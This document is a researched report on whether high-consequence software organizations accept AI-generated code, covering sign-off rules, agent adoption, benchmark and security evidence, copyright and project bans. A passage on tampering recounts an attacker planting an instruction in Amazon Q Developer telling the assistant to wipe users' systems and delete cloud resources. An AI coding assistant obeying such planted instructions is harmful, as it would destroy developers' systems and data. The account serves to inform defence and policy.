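# How high-consequence software organizations decide whether to accept AI-generated code

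## What does it mean to accept code, and why does AI authorship matter?

An organization accepts code when someone with the authority to do so lets a change into the version of the software that the organization builds, ships and is responsible for. For most of the history of software, a person wrote that change, but now a language model may have written some or all of it. Organizations whose software can endanger people's lives, money or security now have to decide whether to accept such code, and on what terms. Some refuse it, others attach conditions, and many have made no rule.

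AI-generated code is source code that a language model wrote, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. A ban on such code may not cover two related uses of AI. A manufacturer can build an AI model into a product, for instance to read medical scans, where the concern is how the model behaves in use. People also use AI to find bugs in existing code, which produces a report that need not become part of the product.

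### High-consequence software

Software is high-consequence if its failure can do serious harm, even if the software is small or simple. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which runs in the core of the Windows operating system, crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system, and some customers could not reach their money or make payments for weeks. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the aircraft's nose down because of bad data from one sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. US regulators have recorded cases in which infusion pumps, which meter drugs into a patient's vein, registered one key press as several, an error that can turn a rate of 10 into 100. In 1991 a rounding error in the clock of a Patriot missile battery grew over days of continuous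 running until the battery looked for an incoming missile in the wrong place, and 28 American soldiers died.

These failures happened without AI. In the Boeing case, the software did roughly what its designers had specified. A fair comparison is therefore between AI-generated code and human-written code that has gone through organizations' existing checks, including any faults that remain.

### The path of a change

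A developer might fix a bug in a network driver for Linux, the operating-system kernel used in Android phones, most servers and a lot of medical and industrial equipment.

She starts on her own machine, where she edits the code, compiles it and tries it out. She alone is responsible for it at this stage, and nobody else can see how she produced it. She then submits it for review. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, she would open a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it joins the project's code. Linux developers mostly email their changes for review instead. By submitting the code, she takes public responsibility for where it came from.

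Next, automated systems build the software with her change and run whatever tests the project has. A pass means that the code did what the tests checked for, and the people who wrote the tests are responsible for how much the tests cover. Then a maintainer, someone with authority to accept or reject changes, reads the code, asks questions and often sends it back. If satisfied, the maintainer merges it. Merging is acceptance in the strict sense, and from then on the maintainer shares responsibility for the code, partly because the author may disappear and the maintainer will have to repair it.

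Release and deployment follow. The people who run the release freeze the code, test it as a whole and publish a numbered version, and they are responsible for what they let in. A pump manufacturer or a bank then builds that version into a product or service, tests it again and installs it. Legal responsibility shifts to that company at this stage. Linux's license provides no warranty, so a manufacturer that uses Linux in a pump cannot recover the cost of a failure from the maintainer. The manufacturer answers to regulators and customers for everything in the pump, including code that others wrote.

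The change has now been accepted several times, each time by people who knew less about how it was written. The process is much the same inside a company, where a colleague reviews the change and the employer is responsible for the work of both the author and the reviewer.

### What a sign-off certifies

The formal part of the developer's promise is one line at the end of her commit message, the description saved with a set of changes. The line reads "Signed-off-by", followed by her name and email address. By adding it, she certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement from the Linux documentation that Android's source code and many other projects reproduce. The DCO requires one of three things to be true: she created the code in whole or in part and has the right to submit it under the project's license; she built it on earlier work whose license allows this; or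 someone else certified it and she is passing it on unmodified. She also agrees, under the last clause in OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin*, that the project may keep a public record of her contribution indefinitely.

Maintainers who pass the change upward add their own sign-offs, so the finished commit lists the people who handled it. According to the user guide for Gerrit, a code-review tool, the kernel developers adopted this procedure to track who did what as changes moved through several layers of maintainers.

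The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) is a promise about rights that a person has to make, and it doesn't cover whether the code works. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line because only humans can legally certify the DCO. It requires the human submitter to review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the licensing rules, sign off personally and take full responsibility for it.

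### Three ways for a model to write code

Autocomplete offers the next line or block as the developer types, and she accepts or dismisses each suggestion. With prompted generation, she describes what she wants in a chat window, gets back a function or a file, and copies it into the project herself. Either way, she sees the code at least briefly before it enters the project.

Coding agents remove that guarantee. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools and works toward a given goal. The program around the model sends it the task, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a file, editing it or running the tests. The program carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model. Depending on the setup, a developer may approve every action before it runs, or none. The loop repeats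 until the model marks the task complete, and some agents then commit the code and open the pull request too.

People give agents substantial work. Robbes and colleagues classified 790 commits co-authored by the agent Claude Code and found that 36% added features and 30% fixed bugs. In an earlier study of human commits, 17% added features.

### Three assumptions under strain

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) gives the clearest explanation of why AI authorship matters even if the code passes the same tests and review. Open-source development depends on assumptions about contributors, and coding agents make all of them less reliable at once.

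Reviewers constantly rely on the author's understanding of a patch. They ask why one step comes before another and expect an answer from the person who chose the order. Someone who took the code from a model may have no answer, or may put the question to the model and paste back its reply. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand their entire submission and be ready to respond to review comments. Reviewers could once infer, imperfectly, that whoever had written a patch understood it. That inference is now much weaker, even though programmers have always pasted in code they half understood and a careful person can understand every line a model wrote.

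Another assumption is that the author can vouch for the code's origin. Developers train models on enormous amounts of other people's code, and the output doesn't list its sources. The Linux kernel's rule determines who is responsible if a model has reproduced someone's licensed work, but that person has no obvious way to find out whether it has. One objection is that Linux accepted tool-generated code long before chatbots. The examples in the kernel documentation include both a chatbot's output and fixes from Coccinelle, a program that applies one editing pattern across many files. However, a reviewer can read a Coccinelle script, run it again and get the same edits, while rerunning a prompt may produce different code.

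AI authorship also matters because it changes how much effort a submission takes. Writing a large change used to take far more work than reading it, which discouraged people from submitting worthless ones. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, who observed that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". It also describes a 19,000-line pull request that a member of the Node.js steering committee generated with Claude Code, after which more than 80 developers petitioned for a project-wide ban. Agents' changes also tend to be broader. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that about 87% of the pull requests agents started on GitHub touch several files, compared with 79% of the rest.

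Some evidence points the other way. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) tracked pull requests in critical open-source repositories and found that maintainers rejected a smaller share of them as agents' contributions grew. The contributions may be decent, but the rejection rate would also fall if tired reviewers were approving more code with less scrutiny. The same article describes volunteers, often one or two to a codebase, who are worn out by manual checking.

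### Five kinds of rule

Organizations have responded with rules of five kinds.

1. An outright ban. The organization refuses AI-generated code everywhere, and how good the code is becomes beside the point.
2. A ban for certain components. The organization keeps AI-generated code out of the parts where a fault would do most harm, cryptography for example, and allows it in the rest. Aviation already grades software by the harm a failure could do, so the idea has a precedent.
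3. Permission with disclosure. Contributors may use AI if they tell the reviewers, in the pull request or in a disclosure trailer, a line such as "Assisted-by" at the end of the commit message.
4. Permission with human accountability. A person must review the code, understand it and answer for it. People often call this keeping a human in the loop.
5. No AI-specific rule. The code faces the same tests and review as any other.

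Real policies mix these. Linux requires human accountability, and the rules that shipped with Linux 7.0 also called for an Assisted-by line, as It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reported. Yang and colleagues found that some projects deliberately have no AI-specific rule and hold AI-assisted work to their existing quality standards. More often, projects without a rule probably just haven't addressed AI. Hora and colleagues found written AI policies in only 245 of the 2,000 most popular repositories they searched.

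### How widely developers use coding agents

Coding agents often leave traces, such as configuration files, co-author lines in commits, and recognizable branch names. Robbes and colleagues searched for these in 128,018 GitHub projects, each with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. The "close to 30%" that Hora and colleagues cite is the upper estimate from this search for February 2026. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives the Robbes team's earlier figure, and the team's *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) examines newly created projects. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) summarizes GitHub's own published count of pull requests.

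| Date | Unit counted | Share with signs of an agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GitHub projects | 15–19% | *Promises, Perils* |
| February 2026 | Established projects | 22–29% | Robbes and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Projects created since late August 2025 | 72–76% | *Agentic Very Much!* |
| May 2026 | Established projects, updated estimate | 32–38% | Robbes and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Pull requests in critical repositories | 10%, up from 2% in October 2025 | AI World |
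| September 2026 | Pull requests across GitHub | Over 40%, up from 17% in March | EconoTimes |

The project estimates are ranges because developers can switch off the traces that agents leave. Among new projects with agent files, only 73% also had commits marked as an agent's. The researchers assumed that projects without agent files hid agent commits at the same rate, so they scaled the visible count from 1,510 to about 2,062. Even the higher figure is probably too low, because a developer who checks an agent's work and commits it by hand may leave no trace of the agent.

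These numbers all measure use of the tools, not the share of code that AI wrote. A single configuration file is enough for a project to count as an adopter, and the median share of commits with an agent's mark was only about 10% in established projects and close to 30% in new ones. A marked commit is also ambiguous, because the developer may have rewritten half of it or never read it. GitHub's count has the same limit because it covers pull requests that began with an agent's draft, regardless of what happened to the draft afterwards.

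The highest figures also don't come from the software with the most at stake. The new projects are heavily weighted toward AI tools, and fewer of them use C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and many embedded devices. Researchers can't see most company code, though Robbes and colleagues suspect that use is higher there because employers pay for the tools. For software that many others depend on, the closest figure is AI World's 10% in May. GitHub counted 17% across its whole platform two months earlier, although the two counts may have used different methods to detect agents.

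## How reliable and secure is AI-generated code on current evidence?

The best current models write code that passes most of the tests researchers set. They do less well when their code is judged by the standards of people who maintain real projects, and the highest score there is about 49%. Studies of security have conflicting results, and almost none covered software that lives depend on.

### Passing the tests

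Most coding benchmarks give the model a copy of a real project and a description of a bug or missing feature, then test the code after the model edits it. On SWE-Bench Pro, which takes its tasks from public GitHub projects, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 58.6%.

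Newer benchmarks use longer tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks with a limit of 20 hours each, including rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 69.9%.

Private company code seems to be harder. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses codebases licensed from real businesses and has ten tasks of the kind their engineers do, such as getting billing right or calculating taxes. The best model, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 31 of its 80 attempts (38.8%). Ten tasks is a tiny sample, and one or two unusual ones could change the figure a lot, but of these benchmarks, this one comes closest to testing a bank's software.

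A pass is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a hospital pump lets patients give themselves painkiller by pressing a button, and the requirement is at most four doses in any 60-minute period. A model writes this function and three tests, with times in minutes:

```python
def may_dose(now, past_doses):
    this_hour = [t for t in past_doses if t // 60 == now // 60]
    return len(this_hour) < 4

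assert may_dose(30, [5, 10, 15])           # fourth dose: allow
assert not may_dose(50, [5, 10, 15, 20])   # fifth dose: refuse
assert may_dose(90, [5, 10, 15, 20])       # over an hour later: allow
```

All three tests pass, and they run every line of the function. But the function counts doses within a clock hour, while the limit applies to any 60 minutes. A patient who takes four doses at minutes 56 to 59 can take four more at minutes 60 to 63, which makes eight doses in seven minutes.

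A person could easily misread a requirement too, but an AI model often writes both the function and its tests, so the same misreading can end up in both. More tests from the same model may not reveal the error. Someone has to compare the code with the requirement, or write tests from the requirement without looking at the code.

### Whether a maintainer would merge it

In experiments, the evaluation group METR found that models that do well on test-based benchmarks often produce patches that human maintainers wouldn't accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as a reason for building a different kind of benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin.

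More than 20 open-source developers wrote the FrontierCode tasks from projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent gets a short description and the project's guidelines, about what a human contributor would have. Grading then covers several things:

- Tests check that the patch does what the task asked, and other checks confirm that the project still builds and follows its style rules.
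- A scope check looks for changes to files that the task gave no reason to touch.
- The graders run the agent's own tests on the old, broken code. The tests have to fail there, because a test that passes without the fix isn't testing the fix.
- A language model reads the patch for quality.

Some criteria are blockers, which means the maintainer would refuse a patch that failed any of them. Such a patch scores zero. Any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

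Some blockers don't affect how the program behaves today. One task asked for a new function to print every warning in a project. Opus 4.8 repeatedly used it for only the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user would see identical text, but if someone later redirected warnings elsewhere, those remaining lines would still go to the error output. A low FrontierCode score is therefore not a defect rate. The checks also have gaps. The three dosing tests above would pass the old-code check because they fail on any codebase that lacks the function they test.

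Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on October 27, 2026, draws on 55% more repositories than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers what a careful engineer would infer without being told. For example, if the task describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighboring code, the agent should fix both.

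Fable 5.2 has the highest score so far, at 49.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the October launch with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%, though Franzen notes that it ran at a lower effort setting than Fable. Kimi K3 came last of the eight models in the launch table, with 17.7%. Extra computing doesn't reliably improve scores. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the cheaper setting below it.

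These percentages are average scores, not merge rates. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero and no patch can score above 100%, so Fable 5.2's average of 49.1% implies that it cleared every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts, and probably in somewhat more. Cognition's table also has no scores for people, which might be low too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, after audits that often found edge cases in the originals. One audit found a security hole in code that human maintainers had already accepted.

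Scores on these tests go out of date very fast. When Lu and colleagues published the first version on June 8, 2026, the best model scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Within days, Fable 5 scored 29.3%. Much of the gap between that score and Fable 5's 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro comes from harder tasks, so the gap doesn't show that most code that passes its tests is unmergeable. On all 150 tasks in the first version, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%, which is closer to its 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro.

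### After the merge

Maintainers keep working on code long after they accept it. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 37,623 pull requests in 2,807 public GitHub projects. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. For each merged pull request, he counted commits over the next 90 days to the file it had changed most. He also searched for reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change. The merge rates below are calculated from his counts.

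| Author | Merged | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 63 |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 495 |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 76 |
| People | 76% | 11.5% | 52 |

Only Codex and Devin have revert rates that differ from people's by more than chance would explain, and in opposite directions. On this evidence, "AI-generated code" is a poor category for an organization's decisions, since the products differ more from each other than from people. But developers didn't assign tasks to the agents at random. They may have given Codex small, clear jobs or thrown away its bad drafts before opening a pull request, which would lower its revert rate. Revert rates also exclude faults that nobody noticed.

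The difference in the number of later commits between Claude Code's pull requests and people's was negligible. Per 100 changed lines, Claude Code's had a median of 0.5 later commits against 5.3 for people, mostly because its pull requests were more than nine times as long.

So the feared increase in repair work didn't appear within 90 days, at least in popular projects with the agents of early 2025. However, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) cites a large study of AI-authored commits in which developers never fixed a substantial share of the problems the AI had introduced. Ninety days is also a short time for a company that may have to maintain a pump or a payment system for twenty years.

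### Security flaws compared with human code

In a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues at Stanford, programmers given an AI assistant wrote less secure code than programmers without one, and were more confident that their code was secure. Sandelin (2026), in *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?*, recounts that those who wrote the least secure code rated their trust in the AI at 4.0 out of 5, while those who wrote the most secure code rated it at 1.5.

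People still cite this result, but it is out of date. The assistant ran on a model from before ChatGPT and made suggestions to a person who did the rest of the work. The evidence was mixed even then. Kraishan points out that a similar experiment by Sandoval and colleagues reached partly different conclusions.

Other tests check the code a model produces without a programmer's involvement. In a 2021 test, about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions were vulnerable in situations where security mattered. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a later finding that 45% of samples from AI models failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better. Improta and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, chosen because they tend to cause trouble, and got security warnings on about a third. The three tests differ too much to show a trend, but they show nothing like the rapid improvement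 on functional tests.

Improta and colleagues made the largest direct comparison of AI-generated and human-written code. They collected functions that people had written in more than 34,000 open-source projects, took the short description attached to each, and had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen write the same function from that description. They then ran the resulting 787,562 pairs through automatic scanners. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security problems, and more severe ones. In C, by contrast, the human versions had more of the high-severity memory errors.

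The C result matters because many operating systems and much device software are written in C. But the AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, which may explain the result, since a shorter function that handles fewer cases has fewer chances to mishandle memory. The models also wrote from a description alone, whereas a coding agent works with the surrounding project.

Kraishan found possible weaknesses in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. He searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness, such as a password written directly into the code. Claude Code had the highest rate at 9.5%, but that represents only about 23 pull requests, and its changes were unusually large.

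*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that commits written by the agent alone introduced flagged vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate of commits that a person and an agent wrote together. These figures imply that the rate for joint commits was only about 1.2 times the human rate.

That last number may partly explain why the two studies differ. Someone who submits a pull request to a popular project has usually given the code some attention before showing it to strangers, while a commit from a hands-off session may have had none. If so, supervision matters more than whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The figures also can't rule out that people let agents run freely on throwaway projects where they don't care much about security.

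All these comparisons count suspicious patterns, which attackers may not be able to exploit. *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) distinguishes a hazard, a flaw that exists in the code, from a risk, a flaw that an attacker can actually reach and exploit. Scanners mostly find hazards. They can also miss flaws that depend on context. For example, a scanner looking for stray passwords would find nothing wrong with the dosing function.

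### The same mistake in many products

An organization that compares its own AI-generated code with its own human-written code will miss one problem that appears only across organizations. For example, ten companies might each need the same small routine, in which any author has a 5% chance of making a particular mistake.

Suppose ten companies need the same routine, and each independently written version has a 5% chance of containing a particular mistake. If ten people write the routines independently, there's about a 40% chance that at least one product contains the mistake, and practically no chance that all ten do. If all ten companies instead get the same answer from one model, there's a 5% chance that all ten products contain the mistake and a 95% chance that none do. The average number of faulty products is the same in both cases, but in the second, an attacker who finds the mistake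 can exploit all ten products. The second case is also much worse for a regulator worried about every bank failing on the same morning.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, because their output changes with the prompt and the surrounding code. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) compares office automation scripts that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini wrote from identical prompts. Every script had exploitable vulnerabilities. Of the 17 kinds found, nine appeared in code from all three products and 14 in code from at least two. Switching supplier would therefore have removed few of the problems.

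The study has clear limits. It used Claude Code for the security review, so its findings depend on what another language model classified as a vulnerability. It also had no human comparison group, and busy office workers might well have made the same nine mistakes. Some of the overlap probably comes from errors that were already common in the human code the models learned from.

Sandelin, who works on AI at a NATO agency, argues that the many coding tools are built on only a few models, perhaps three or four, with heavily overlapping training data. He advises having a different model review the code, because a model checking its own work is likely to have the same blind spots. That seems right, though Kahn and Hastings' results suggest that a second model may share many of those blind spots.

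Flaws can also be repeated within a single codebase. Agents read the existing code before they write, which normally helps them match its style and structure, but *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes how they can copy its insecure patterns into new code too. This is a concern for organizations with decades of old code, because their agents would have many old patterns to copy.

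### Tampering with models and tools

The mistakes discussed so far are unintentional. Someone can also tamper with a model, or with the tool built around it, so that it produces harmful code or takes harmful actions. The developer may not notice, because the tool works normally the rest of the time.

In July 2025 an attacker got a malicious instruction into the official version of Amazon's coding assistant extension, Amazon Q Developer, and Amazon's normal distribution channel offered that version to the public for two days. The extension had more than 964,000 installations. According to Sandelin, the instruction told the assistant to wipe users' systems and delete their cloud resources, and it did no damage only because the attacker had made an error. The attack targeted developers' machines and accounts, so it isn't an example of harmful code reaching a finished product, but it shows that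 an organization with careful rules about AI-generated code can still depend on the security of a supplier's release process.

### What the evidence can't settle

Hardly any of this evidence comes from safety-critical software. Kraishan's security analysis covers only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which are common on the web but rare in flight controls. The FrontierCode tasks come from well-known open-source projects. Improta and colleagues include C, but only as single functions, not as part of a device's software. Manufacturers of pumps, aircraft and weapons seldom publish their code or defect records, so researchers can rarely study them.

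Even with better access, sample size would remain a problem. If a model wrote a safety function correctly in 150 out of 150 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence, by the statistical rule of three. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million times would take about three million trials without a failure. Benchmarks with a few hundred tasks can rank models, but they can't establish a failure rate that low.

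High-consequence organizations also check code far more thoroughly than a typical GitHub project does. They need to know how many faults remain after that checking and whether more remain when a model wrote the code, but none of these studies measured that. Aitel and Geer wrote in mid-2025 that experts no longer knew whether AI-generated code was safer, riskier or just vulnerable in different ways. There are now at least some competing answers for web software, but experts still don't know for the software in a pacemaker or a flight computer.

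## Why do some open-source projects ban AI-generated code?

The first bans, in 2024, shared a concern about copyright. Projects couldn't tell whose work a model might have repeated, so they refused all of its output. Newer bans depend more on a project's need for contributors who understand its code. Some maintainers doubt they will find such contributors among people who submit AI-generated code. Both reasons would apply even if AI-generated code were as good as human code. Some projects also cite poor quality, but that argument has become less convincing over time.

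### What the bans cover

Gentoo's council voted unanimously to ban AI-generated code, and Górny announced the ban in April 2024. NetBSD added its own rule a month later (*Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website*, 2024), and QEMU did so in 2025 (*Code provenance*). The tracking site Open Source Says No quotes the rules of Servo and Zig, and Game Industry Library summarizes Godot's.

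| Project | What it is | What it refuses | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Linux distribution | Any content made with the help of AI language tools | Adopted April 2024 |
| NetBSD | Operating system | Code from a language model, unless the core team approves it in writing first | Adopted May 2024 |
| QEMU | Emulator that runs virtual machines | Any contribution that maintainers know or suspect includes AI output | Adopted June 2025, in force October 2026 |
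| Servo | Browser engine | Content from language models or other "probabilistic tools" | In force October 2026 |
| Zig | Programming language | Use of language models for patches, pull requests and issues | In force October 2026 |
| Godot | Game engine | Code that a person didn't write, and AI in code review | In force June 2026 |

The Gentoo and NetBSD rules are more than two years old, and either project may have changed its rule since.

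Some of the bans can be reconsidered or allow exceptions. Gentoo's council can reconsider its ban if someone makes the case for a tool without copyright, ethical or quality problems. QEMU lets contributors use AI for research, debugging and static analysis (automatic checks of code without running it), as long as they don't include the output in the patch. They can also ask for an exception by explaining why they could credibly certify the DCO for a particular use. Bonzini cautions in *docs/code-provenance* that an exception doesn't solve the copyright problem and only means the project is comfortable with the contributor's argument.

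Projects are both tightening and loosening their restrictions on AI-generated code. In July 2026, members of Codeberg, the nonprofit that hosts Zig's code, voted to stop hosting software that is "mostly" AI-generated (Sneddon, *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code*, 2026). That autumn, a developer of the mapping program QGIS proposed a strict ban (nyalldawson, *Add QEP428*). But in November, Libreboot, which makes the firmware that starts a computer, replaced its total ban with a policy of reducing AI-generated code and allowing exceptions (Linuxiac, *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy*, 2026).

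### Why a contributor may be unable to sign

Suppose a QEMU contributor asks a model for a function that reads a disk-image format. She gets 60 lines back and wants to submit them. To sign off, she has to certify one of the DCO's three alternatives:

- Under clause (a), she created the code at least in part and has the right to submit it. If she rewrote half of it, "in part" is true. Her right to submit the other half still depends on where it came from.
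- Under clause (b), she built on earlier work that has a suitable license. She would need to know what that work was, and the model doesn't tell her.
- Under clause (c), another person certified the code and gave it to her. The model isn't a person, and nobody at the company that sells it has certified those 60 lines.

QEMU's policy states that it is unclear how anyone could comply with clause (b) or (c) of the Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO) for model output. It doesn't discuss clause (a), which is a gap because a contributor who had heavily edited the output would rely on that clause. According to the cover letter in QEMU's *docs* patch series, the policy's author worried that his draft read too much into the DCO. The colleague who revived the draft thought the text was basically fine, and added that relaxing a policy is easier than tightening it.

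QEMU gives little weight to any assurance from AI companies that users can license the output however they like. The commit message behind its ban, in OpenBMC's copy of QEMU's history, says the vendors have "an inherent conflict of interest".

Linux uses the same certificate as QEMU but allows AI-generated code. In *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, Corbet (2025) reports that one developer asked how maintainers could know whether a patch contained copyrighted material. Sasha Levin, who had used a model to write a kernel patch, answered that the submitter's sign-off exists for this purpose. Corbet points out that the submitter is probably no better able to judge than the maintainer. QEMU's developers object to asking contributors to promise something they can't check.

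### What happens if the model repeats someone's code

Suppose the 60 lines closely match a function from a program under the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL lets anyone use the code, but whoever distributes a program that contains it must offer the whole program's source code on the same terms. The contributor and the reviewer may not notice the match. In the US, accidental copying isn't a defense against a copyright claim, although it can reduce the damages.

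The consequences depend on the license of the project that accepted the code. NetBSD's permissive license lets companies use its code in closed products. If AI output brought GPL code into NetBSD, a router manufacturer relying on that license would unknowingly breach the GPL by distributing the code without offering its source. NetBSD already had a rule against "tainted" code, meaning code that someone other than the committer wrote, and Hackaday's *NetBSD bans AI generated code from commits* (2024) explains the addition of AI output to that rule as protection against this kind of mixing.

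QEMU is under the GPL. If the copied function was under a compatible version of that license, QEMU could probably keep it after restoring the original author's copyright notice. It couldn't keep code from a proprietary program, or from an open-source program whose license conflicts with QEMU's.

A GPL project has a different problem if the model's output isn't copied from anyone's code. The project enforces its terms through copyright, so if nobody owns the copyright to a passage, anyone can use it in a closed-source product. NetBSD's license already allows this, so NetBSD would lose almost nothing.

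In either case, a copied function gets harder to remove with time, as developers write code that depends on it and companies ship it. Bonzini proposed in *docs/devel* (2026) that QEMU narrow its ban for this reason. Contributors could use AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, where a problem would be easy to undo. AI would still be banned for core code unless a maintainer agreed beforehand. Bonzini made the proposal in May, and QEMU's total ban was still in place in October.

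Replying to a fellow QEMU developer's proposal, Peter Maydell objected to letting individual maintainers make exceptions for core code. He reasoned that a maintainer can choose to take on extra reviewing work, but if the worry is having to remove tainted code later, one person shouldn't be able to waive the rule, because the whole project would have to deal with the consequences. Michael Tsirkin suggested that a maintainer might recognize code so specific to QEMU that it couldn't be a copy. That works for code that connects two parts of QEMU, but much less well for a standard algorithm that thousands of programs contain.

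### What the law has settled

Two legal questions are easy to confuse: whether anyone owns a model's output, and whether that output infringes someone else's copyright.

US law is fairly clear about who owns AI output. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that copyright protects only what a human authored, and that prompts alone don't make the user the author. A person can still own the parts they wrote, or a sufficiently creative selection or modification of the output. In March 2025, a federal appeals court ruled similarly in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, upholding the Office's refusal to register an image whose applicant had named a machine as its only author.

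A project can still face an infringement claim over text that its user doesn't own, because the text may copy something that someone else owns. Courts have left more of this question open. In *Doe v. GitHub*, filed in 2022, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding assistant Copilot. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, including one about missing copyright notices, because the programmers hadn't shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code, and they appealed. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a judge found that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but the authors who sued hadn't alleged that the model gave users infringing copies. A Munich court did rule on repeated text in November 2025, holding OpenAI liable for song lyrics that its models had memorized.

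The defendants in these cases built or sold the models, and none was a project that had merely accepted a contribution. Bonzini wrote in May 2026 that projects which accept AI-assisted work had so far avoided serious legal trouble. This is some evidence that the risk is small, but coding agents have been common for only about two years, and copyright disputes can start late. Kernel developers remember SCO, which sued IBM in 2003 over Unix code it said was in Linux. The case lasted until 2021, although SCO never established its central claims. A lawsuit could badly hurt volunteers who lack a company's lawyers, even if they eventually won.

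Defenders of AI-assisted work also point out that people copy code from websites and former employers, and that projects have always accepted that risk. But someone who pastes in a function usually knows it and can often name the source, while a contributor who uses a model may have copied code without any way of finding out.

A model can write excellent code that belongs to someone else, so better coding ability doesn't remove the copyright problem. Filters that block exact matches with public code help somewhat, but they can miss a close paraphrase. Court decisions or tools that trace output to its sources would weaken this argument for a ban more than higher benchmark scores would.

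### Zig's case for investing in people

In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026), Loris Cro, who works for the foundation that develops Zig, argues for a ban without mentioning copyright. He observes that a maintainer could often make a change faster alone than by helping a newcomer improve a pull request. Zig's maintainers help anyway, because most of the value comes later, once the contributor has learned the codebase and needs little supervision. He calls this contributor poker, after the saying that you play the person, not the cards.

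Suppose a maintainer needs ten hours to help a newcomer make a change and four to make the same change alone. Each newcomer then takes six extra hours of the maintainer's time. If one in ten stays, the project spends 60 extra hours to gain a regular contributor, who only has to save it more than 60 hours over several years to make the help worthwhile. If only one in 50 stays, the extra time rises to 300 hours, and the maintainer may do better to stop helping newcomers.

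Cro thinks that people who submit AI-generated code are less likely to be good contributors. Zig received pull requests that didn't compile and first contributions 10,000 lines long. Some people said they hadn't used AI, then gave reviewers answers that contained a model's mistakes. He accepts that someone could use AI and still be a good contributor, but Zig already has more pull requests than it can review, so he sees no reason to take the extra risk. He thinks critics who call the ban unenforceable misunderstand its purpose, which is to reduce that risk.

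The argument is weak in its estimate of which contributors will stay. Cro gives examples of contributors who proved valuable, including one who did extensive work on Zig's cryptography library, but no figures comparing people who use AI with people who don't. The ban may also turn away experienced engineers who now use agents all day at work, and the pool of people who don't use agents is probably shrinking.

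The argument would still hold if models improved, and it might become stronger, because someone who can get a mergeable patch from a model without reading the codebase has less reason to learn it. The argument would lose its force only if a project no longer needed many people who understood its code, and it would be strange for the developers of a compiler or an operating system to plan on that.

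Godot's foundation bans AI-generated code because, according to Game Industry Library, it wants contributors who know the engine well enough to debug and take responsibility for what they submit.

### What a polished patch no longer proves

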